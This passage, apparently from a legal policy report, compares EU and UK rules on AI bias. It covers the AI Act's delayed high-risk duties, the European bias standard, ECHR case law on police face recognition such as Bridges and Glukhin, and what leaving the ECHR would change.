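The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. When it became clear that the technical standards would not be ready, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until it had confirmed standards and other tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

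The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including those for recruitment, credit and policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a vendor could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without examining its training data under Article 10. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems that public authorities use.

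It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave a biased model as it is, because correcting it would trigger the full set of duties.

Until December 2027, the EU and Great Britain differ less than one would expect from the AI Act. Outside platform work, employers in Dublin and Leeds can both buy recruitment software whose vendor had no duty under AI law to test it for bias, and both are liable if the software discriminates.

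### Which British companies the Act covers

The AI Act applies to providers that sell a system in the EU, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A Leeds vendor sells a recruitment tool to a Dublin employer | Yes, and the vendor must appoint a representative in the EU |
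| A London bank runs a model in London to score customers in Dublin | Yes, because it uses the scores in the EU |
| A Leeds agency ranks candidates for a client in Dublin | Yes, because the client uses the ranking in the EU |
| A Leeds employer uses an American tool to fill jobs in Leeds | No, even if the vendor sells the same tool in the EU |
| Someone living in Cork applies for one of those Leeds jobs | No, because the employer uses the result in Leeds |

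The EU GDPR, by contrast, applies to companies outside the EU if they target or monitor people there. If the Leeds employer advertises its jobs to people in Ireland, the EU GDPR may protect the applicant from Cork even though the AI Act does not. A company in Belfast is in the same position as one in Leeds unless the UK and the EU agree to apply the AI Act in Northern Ireland.

Providers of recruitment and credit systems can check their own compliance. They draw up the documentation, declare that the system meets the requirements, attach the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. No outside body has to test the system for bias, so a CE mark on a recruitment tool will show that the vendor has declared it compliant but will not certify that it is fair.

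### Britain without an AI statute

The British approach dates from a March 2023 white paper, in which the Conservative government decided against a single AI law or regulator. Instead, it asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness, in their own fields. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* presents this as a deliberate choice and rejects the view that Britain is trailing the EU. Ministers said they might later legally require regulators to have regard to the principles, but Parliament has not enacted such a duty, so nobody can sue a company for breaching the fairness principle.

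The ICO and the EHRC are the most important regulators for bias. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, listed data protection and equality law among the rules that already apply to AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. By 2025 the technology secretary expected a bill only in the next parliamentary session, according to HSF Kramer. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority and put the five principles into law, but the government did not back it. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, and DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through sector-specific laws. Lord Holmes secured another debate the following month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*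 (2026), and the minister began the reply with AI's economic potential.

The debate has since moved towards security. In October Narayan, by then minister for AI, told MPs that the government might change its cyber security bill to deal with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control over AI systems (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and listed ten gaps. Its recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights.

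In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a UK-only AI law, arguing that it could cut Britain off from the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that the prime minister and MI6 had spent the previous week warning about AI.

A UK law on cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems would not help a woman whose creditworthiness a model underestimates. The plan most relevant to bias is in the Police Reform Bill, which would create a legal framework for police use of face recognition.

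The British approach has an advantage for people affected by bias, because the Equality Act already applies to the results of any software, high-risk or not. But the Act mainly applies after discrimination has happened, while Article 10 of the EU AI Act should catch some biased systems before anyone uses them.

### The European standard on bias

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. If a provider follows a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers can choose another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

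JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards at the Commission's request. Its draft standard on bias is prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the project to November 2024 and lists an English draft for November 2026. A companion standard on risk management is further ahead. ETUC (2026), the European trade union confederation, reported that the committee had finished that draft in December 2025, and it went out for comment in May 2026.

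Organisations and the public can comment on a draft standard during the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets the committee skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive and leave the comments for the next edition. As a result, a flawed measure of bias could go uncorrected until after companies had started to rely on it.

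In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286, a quality management standard. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the standard's publication nine months later. At that pace, the bias standard would appear around August 2027. The Commission would then have about four months to assess it and publish its reference before the duties begin, but vendors have to design their tools now.

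BSI, the British Standards Institution, remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. Members must adopt European standards as national standards and withdraw any conflicting ones of their own. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft companion standard, confirms that these rules bind members. If the bias standard passes, BSI will have to publish the same text as a British Standard, even though Parliament has had no say in it. The AI Standards Hub's page on *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* shows that an earlier European report on AI bias already has a British edition.

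BSI only has to publish the standard. Following it creates no presumption of compliance under British law, and a company that sells only in Britain can ignore it. It could still be useful in Britain, because the ICO advises employers to ask how a developer tested a recruitment tool for bias. A vendor could use one report based on the standard to answer employers in both Britain and Ireland. A British regulator or judge could also treat the standard as evidence of good practice.

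The same text may come to mean different things in the EU and the UK, however. In a 2016 dispute about defective stone under a Dublin youth centre, the CJEU held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. British courts would be free to read BSI's edition differently.

### What a technical standard cannot settle

A standard can specify which figures a provider should report, how many people a test needs and how to state the margin of error. That would improve on current practice, where vendors choose their own measures. But the figures alone do not establish whether a gap is discrimination.

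A standard could require the vendor of the screening tool in the earlier example to report pass rates overall and within each role. But it could not determine which comparison the law uses, because that depends on whom the employer's rule affects, and judges can disagree about that, as they did in the prison chaplain's case.

Justification depends even more on the employer. Suppose a hospital and an office use the same tool, which gives extra points to applicants who can work at night, and more men than women can. The vendor's test report would be the same for both, but the hospital could probably justify the rule because it needs nurses on its wards overnight, while an office that closes at six could not.

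According to DIN's summary, the draft standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording makes sense because a medical model may need to treat men and women differently, but indirect discrimination does not depend on what the employer wanted. A vendor whose specification rewards unbroken careers might record women's lower scores as intended behaviour. However, the scope also includes bias from design choices, which Meding thinks the Act tends to overlook, so the standard may cover some of what Article 10 misses.

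Even a precise threshold would not protect a company in court, because the presumption covers only the AI Act. If the standard adopted the American four-fifths rule, a European or British judge could still find discrimination in a smaller gap, as the Law Lords did in *Seymour-Smith*. Meding warns that standards on fairness can create a false sense of safety. Small employers are most at risk because they are likely to trust a certificate without question.

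### The Council of Europe's convention

The UK and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 10 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires countries to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities involving AI respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination under international and domestic law. It also requires measures to overcome inequalities and achieve fair outcomes, in line with countries' existing human rights obligations.

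The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following the end of a three-month period after that requirement is met (Council of Europe). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. By October, the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified (Dutch government Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

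In June 2026 a peer asked when the UK would ratify the convention. The minister gave no date and said that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and allows regulation sector by sector, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026).

Ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention would change little in the UK. Article 10 refers back to each country's own discrimination law, so the UK could point to the Equality Act. The convention also lets countries choose how to deal with private companies, and the EU has declared that it will use the AI Act. The UK and the EU could therefore both comply while applying different rules to the same recruitment tool. People will not be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights that a government has broken the AI convention, because the court rules on a different treaty, the European Convention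 on Human Rights.

### Whether companies will follow the EU rule everywhere

Some people expect the differences to matter less because companies will build one product to EU standards and sell it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". It is less likely when a company can cheaply separate its EU business from the rest.

No company has yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so there is no direct evidence for AI. The evidence from data protection is mixed. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect, and reported in 2022 that sites, including those the GDPR did not cover, had reduced their connections to outside technology companies. However, the study tracked only the first six months, and dropping a tracker is far simpler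 than testing a model for bias.

Other companies moved their users out of reach of EU law. In 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook transferred about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one. After Brexit, Google and Facebook did the same with their British users. Both companies presented the change as a legal formality, and the UK GDPR still protected these users. But neither company kept them under the EU regime for the sake of having one system.

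The American recruitment software vendors that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined kept to the US four-fifths rule when they sold in Britain, which is also evidence against the claim.

Whether the EU's bias rules spread to Britain will probably depend on the duty and the kind of system. A vendor that trains one recruitment model for all of Europe needs to examine its training data for bias only once, so a Leeds employer that buys the tool also benefits. A lender can more easily train separate models for British and Irish borrowers, and the British model then need not meet Article 10 of the AI Act. Deployers' duties are even easier to confine to the EU. A bank can assess a system's impact on fundamental rights in Dublin without doing so in Leeds, and a CE mark on the tool does not give an applicant rejected in Leeds a right to an explanation under Article 86.

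## 2020 to 2026: what depends on the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) limits how police in both Cardiff and Dublin may use face recognition cameras on a crowd. The UK stayed in the Convention when it left the EU, and the Human Rights Act 1998 still lets people rely on the Convention in British courts. The Conservatives and Reform UK now want to leave it, which would remove some of the rules on how public bodies use AI but keep most of the others.

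The Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament gave it no choice. Judges must take Strasbourg judgments into account, whatever their date, but may ignore CJEU judgments given after 2020. The Human Rights Act binds police forces, councils and government departments. It binds companies only when they carry out public functions, so a job applicant rejected by a supermarket's recruitment software cannot use the Act against the supermarket.

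### Articles 8 and 14

Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as public safety or preventing crime. Judges assess legality and necessity separately. Legality requires published rules clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use a power, and safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Necessity depends on whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

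Article 8 can apply to scoring systems as well as cameras. In February 2020 a court in The Hague relied on it to stop SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined official records to flag people who might commit benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model, so the court could not check whether it disadvantaged poor people or migrants.

Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so a claimant must show that the case falls within the scope of one of those rights, though not that anyone breached it. Judges treat welfare benefits as a form of property, which the Convention protects, so a claimant could use Article 14 against a council whose software flagged more ethnic minority claims for investigation. The Convention contains no right to a job, so someone rejected by the same council's recruitment software usually could not use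 it. The Convention's optional Protocol 12 bans discrimination more generally, but the UK has never signed it.

Within those limits, Article 14 covers more grounds than the Equality Act because its list ends with "other status". In 2008 the House of Lords accepted that homelessness could qualify, although it found the benefit rule in that case justified. If a benefits model gave a homeless person a lower score for having no address, the Equality Act would not help them unless the scoring also disadvantaged a protected group.

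Article 14 also covers indirect discrimination. In *D.H. v Czech Republic* (2007), the Strasbourg court considered tests that schools in Ostrava used when placing children in special schools. Roma children were about 27 times as likely as others to end up in one. The court accepted the statistics as evidence and found discrimination, partly because the tests did not account for how Roma children differed from the majority. The same reasoning would easily apply to a biased scoring model.

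### Bridges v South Wales Police

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the Convention, EU-derived law and domestic law to the same AI system. South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles, and software measured the faces of people walking past and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, the software alerted an officer, who looked at both images before anyone intervened. If there was no match, the software deleted the person's data almost at once. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

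Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition three months later. He lost in the High Court but won on three of five grounds on appeal.

Under Article 8, the judges accepted that the police had the power to use face recognition, but found that their policies left individual officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. One document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and that the number of other people affected did not make it serious.

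The data protection ground concerned the impact assessment that section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires before police use data in risky ways. That section implements an EU directive on police data. The force had discussed Article 8 in its assessment but assumed it was complying, so the assessment failed once the judges found a breach of Article 8. The Information Commissioner also complained that the force had not assessed racial and gender bias, but the judges held that this went beyond the ground of appeal.

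The court therefore considered bias only under the public sector equality duty. Bridges claimed only that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. An expert witness, Anil Jain, explained that such software can make more mistakes with groups that are underrepresented in its training data. The manufacturer refused to disclose its training data, for commercial reasons.

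The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The officer classed about 205 of the people falsely matched (98.5%) as white north European, along with 98% of those correctly matched, and concluded that there was no bias. The judges replied that he did not know who had walked past without causing an alert, so he could not calculate how often the software made mistakes with each group.

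| Others in the crowd | False alerts per 10,000 white people | False alerts per 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 6 |

The 208 alerts could have come from software that was almost three times as error-prone with minorities as with other people, or less than a third as error-prone. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy the duty either, because people also misidentify strangers and because the duty concerns what a public body finds out before it acts. The judges held that the force had not done all it reasonably could.

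| Ground on which Bridges won | Where the rule comes from | What the force got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private life | The Convention, through the Human Rights Act | Its policies did not limit whom officers could look for or where |
| Impact assessment | An EU directive, through the Data Protection Act 2018 | It assumed that it was complying with Article 8 |
| Equality duty | Domestic law, section 149 of the Equality Act | It had not checked the software for racial or gender bias |

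### Glukhin v Russia

Three years later, the Strasbourg court gave its first judgment on face recognition, according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*. The applicant, Nikolay Glukhin, had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. According to the *Glukhin v. Russia* summary on inimoigustegiid.ee, an Estonian human rights guide, Glukhin said that police had identified him by running face recognition on images from a public Telegram channel, then used live face recognition to find and arrest him several days later.

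In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found breaches of Article 8 and of Article 10, on freedom of expression. The court required detailed rules on the scope of face recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, and said the need for safeguards is even greater when police use it live. It also found no "pressing social need" to use it against a peaceful protester. Cocito (2024) points out that the court did not rule the technology out.

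*Glukhin* supports *Bridges* on the need for clear rules, and goes further on necessity where police use facial recognition against protesters. *Glukhin* did not concern bias, so a Black Londoner whom the software misidentifies more often than his white neighbours would get more help from the equality duty.

### The Metropolitan Police case

Such a case did reach the High Court. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the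 Metropolis* (2026). The claimants then challenged the new policy.

They argued only that the policy still gave officers too much discretion, in breach of Articles 8, 10 and 11 (Article 11 protects peaceful assembly). On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. The policy allows live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across with a crime rate, or a rise in crime, in the top quarter for its part of London. Martin Utley, a mathematician instructed by the claimants, first estimated that this definition would let the police put cameras in 85% of the force's district, and later put the figure at 62%. The judges refused to admit his reports because the area a rule covers does not determine whether the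 rule is clear.

The claimants suggested that hotspots might concentrate the cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that discriminatory deployment could make a policy unlawful, but had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge" on the point. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that nobody relied on the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) calls this a missed opportunity and adds that the court did not consider whether the cameras were necessary.

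An equality duty claim about the software itself might have failed anyway, because the Metropolitan Police had commissioned the kind of test South Wales Police lacked. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023, and a police witness said the study showed no statistically significant differences in error rates. Such results hold only for a particular match threshold, because lowering the threshold produces more false alerts. A claim about the choice of locations would have been stronger, because testing the software does not show whether police use it mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

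Thompson said he would appeal, and in *Facial recognition fight* Big Brother Watch asks supporters to help pay for the appeal. *Bridges* remains the leading appeal judgment.

### The planned face recognition law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would regulate police face recognition by statute. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised that independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. Police would be allowed to use it only where they believed wanted people might be present, and a new watchdog would be able to ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

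This would turn much of *Bridges* into statute. At present, police forces have to make reasonable enquiries about bias under a general duty. They would instead have to use software that had passed a specific test. But the bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) listed missing details, including how the law would define necessity and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology and mentioned concerns about bias.

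The EU has set tighter limits. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned live face recognition by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding victims of trafficking or suspects in listed serious crimes. Even for these purposes, police normally need prior approval from a judge or independent authority. Ireland does not have to apply the ban because it has an opt-out from much EU police cooperation. A police force in England can use a general watchlist of people wanted for minor offences, which would be unlawful in most member states.

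### The argument about leaving

Reform UK promised to leave the Convention before the Conservatives did (Jones, 2026, *The Conservatives have followed Reform UK*). Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, adopted the policy in October 2025. In November 2026 the party asked its MPs to sign a pledge to leave (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR*). Ten days later Badenoch extended the commitment to every Conservative candidate at the next election (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish National Party have supported staying.

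The case for leaving the Convention is mostly about immigration. Supporters argue that Strasbourg judges have stretched it far beyond what its drafters intended, that Article 8 and the ban on inhuman treatment in Article 3 prevent ministers from deporting foreign offenders, and that elected politicians should decide such questions. Their best-known example is a Strasbourg judge's temporary order in June 2022, which helped stop the first flight due to take asylum seekers to Rwanda.

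Opponents of leaving the Convention reply that few deportation cases succeed on human rights grounds, that other treaties would still restrict removals, and that the Convention protects everyone in Britain from the state. European Movement UK's *Act now to protect the UK's place in the ECHR* calls the Strasbourg court the "last line of defence" for people's rights. YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?* found that 46% of the public opposed leaving and 29% supported it.

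Keir Starmer's government tried to change how the Convention works without leaving it. In November 2025 the Home Office proposed a law to narrow the use of the right to family life in immigration cases. The following month, governments in the Council of Europe agreed to prepare a joint declaration on migration and the Convention. Both efforts concern migrants, so neither would much change how judges review police cameras or benefits software.

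Those who want to leave the Convention have a serious argument about who should make immigration policy, but it does little to justify removing the same rights from people whom the police scan or a council scores. A government could restrict the use of Article 8 in deportation cases without affecting *Bridges*, whereas withdrawal would affect both.

### What would end, and what would become open to challenge

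A state can leave the Convention by giving six months' notice. Only Greece and Russia have stopped being parties. Greece left in 1970 under its military government and later rejoined, and Russia stopped being a party after the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022. Lawyers disagree about whether British ministers could give notice without an Act of Parliament.

The only certain loss is that, once withdrawal took effect, people in the UK could no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about anything that happened afterwards. The Human Rights Act would remain on the statute book, but its effect would be uncertain because it defines the Convention as the treaty as it has effect "for the time being in relation to the United Kingdom". Ministers could argue that a treaty the UK had left no longer has effect in relation to it. Claimants would reply that the Act lists the rights in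 its own schedule and only Parliament can remove them. A government that had just left the Convention would probably settle the matter by repealing the Act.

The EU's adequacy decision would also continue at first. The European Commission has treated the UK's membership of the Convention as a particularly important part of its assessment, so it would probably review the decision, and campaigners would have a stronger case for challenging it before the CJEU. The UK would not necessarily lose adequacy, since Japan and New Zealand have it without being parties to the Convention. But British intelligence agencies' access to data would come under closer scrutiny if people could no longer complain about it to the European Court of Human Rights.

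The EU could act faster on the police and justice part of the trade agreement, which covers arrest warrants and the exchange of DNA, fingerprints and airline passenger records. Either side can normally end this part with about nine months' notice. If the reason is the UK's withdrawal from the Convention, Article 692 allows it to end on the day the UK leaves, or 15 days after notice if notice is given later. One side would still have to give notice. This part also contains a rule on AI fairness, which would end with it. British authorities that screen passenger records automatically must use non-discriminatory criteria, and may not take a seriously adverse decision about a passenger based on the software alone.

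If the UK left the Convention, the Belfast Agreement would remain in force, but the UK would face a dispute over whether it had breached the Agreement. The Agreement promises "complete incorporation into Northern Ireland law" of the Convention, with access to the courts and remedies for breaches. Some supporters of leaving argue that a domestic statute containing the same rights would be enough. Opponents, including many in Ireland, see membership of the Convention as part of what was agreed. The dispute would not affect Northern Ireland's separate link to six EU equality directives, which comes from the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

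Leaving the ECHR would not affect Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, either. It is separate from the ECHR and open to countries outside the Council, such as Uruguay and Morocco, so the UK could remain a party even if it had to leave the Council. It requires fair processing of personal data and special safeguards for data on race, health and religion. A protocol that the UK signed in 2018, but had not ratified by 2025, would give people a right to have their views considered when software alone makes a significant decision about them.

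### Which AI fairness duties would survive

| Duty | Legal basis | If the UK left the ECHR and repealed the Human Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Not to discriminate in jobs, lending or services | Equality Act | Unchanged |
| To check software for bias before a public body uses it | Public sector equality duty | Unchanged |
| To process data fairly and offer safeguards for automated decisions | UK GDPR | Remains, but some terms would need redefining |
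| To have clear rules for police face recognition | Article 8 | Lost, unless the planned police law replaces it |
| Not to discriminate against homeless people and others outside the Equality Act when paying benefits | Article 14 | Lost |

The UK GDPR's references to fundamental rights now depend on the Human Rights Act, so Parliament would need to revisit them if it repealed the Act. Without a new definition, a lender that relied on legitimate interests could argue that it had to weigh only applicants' ordinary interests, not their fundamental rights, against its own.

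If the UK left the Convention and Bridges brought his case again, he would still win under the equality duty. He would lose the Article 8 ground, which was also the judges' reason for finding fault with the impact assessment. He might try an argument that the Information Commissioner raised in 2020 and the judges declined to consider, that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires police data processing to be "based on law" and that this means clear and foreseeable rules. The Commissioner based that interpretation on the EU directive and the Convention, so a judge bound by neither could easily accept a much looser one. The police would then have to show that the software treated people of different races equally well, but they might not have to publish whom they were using it to find.
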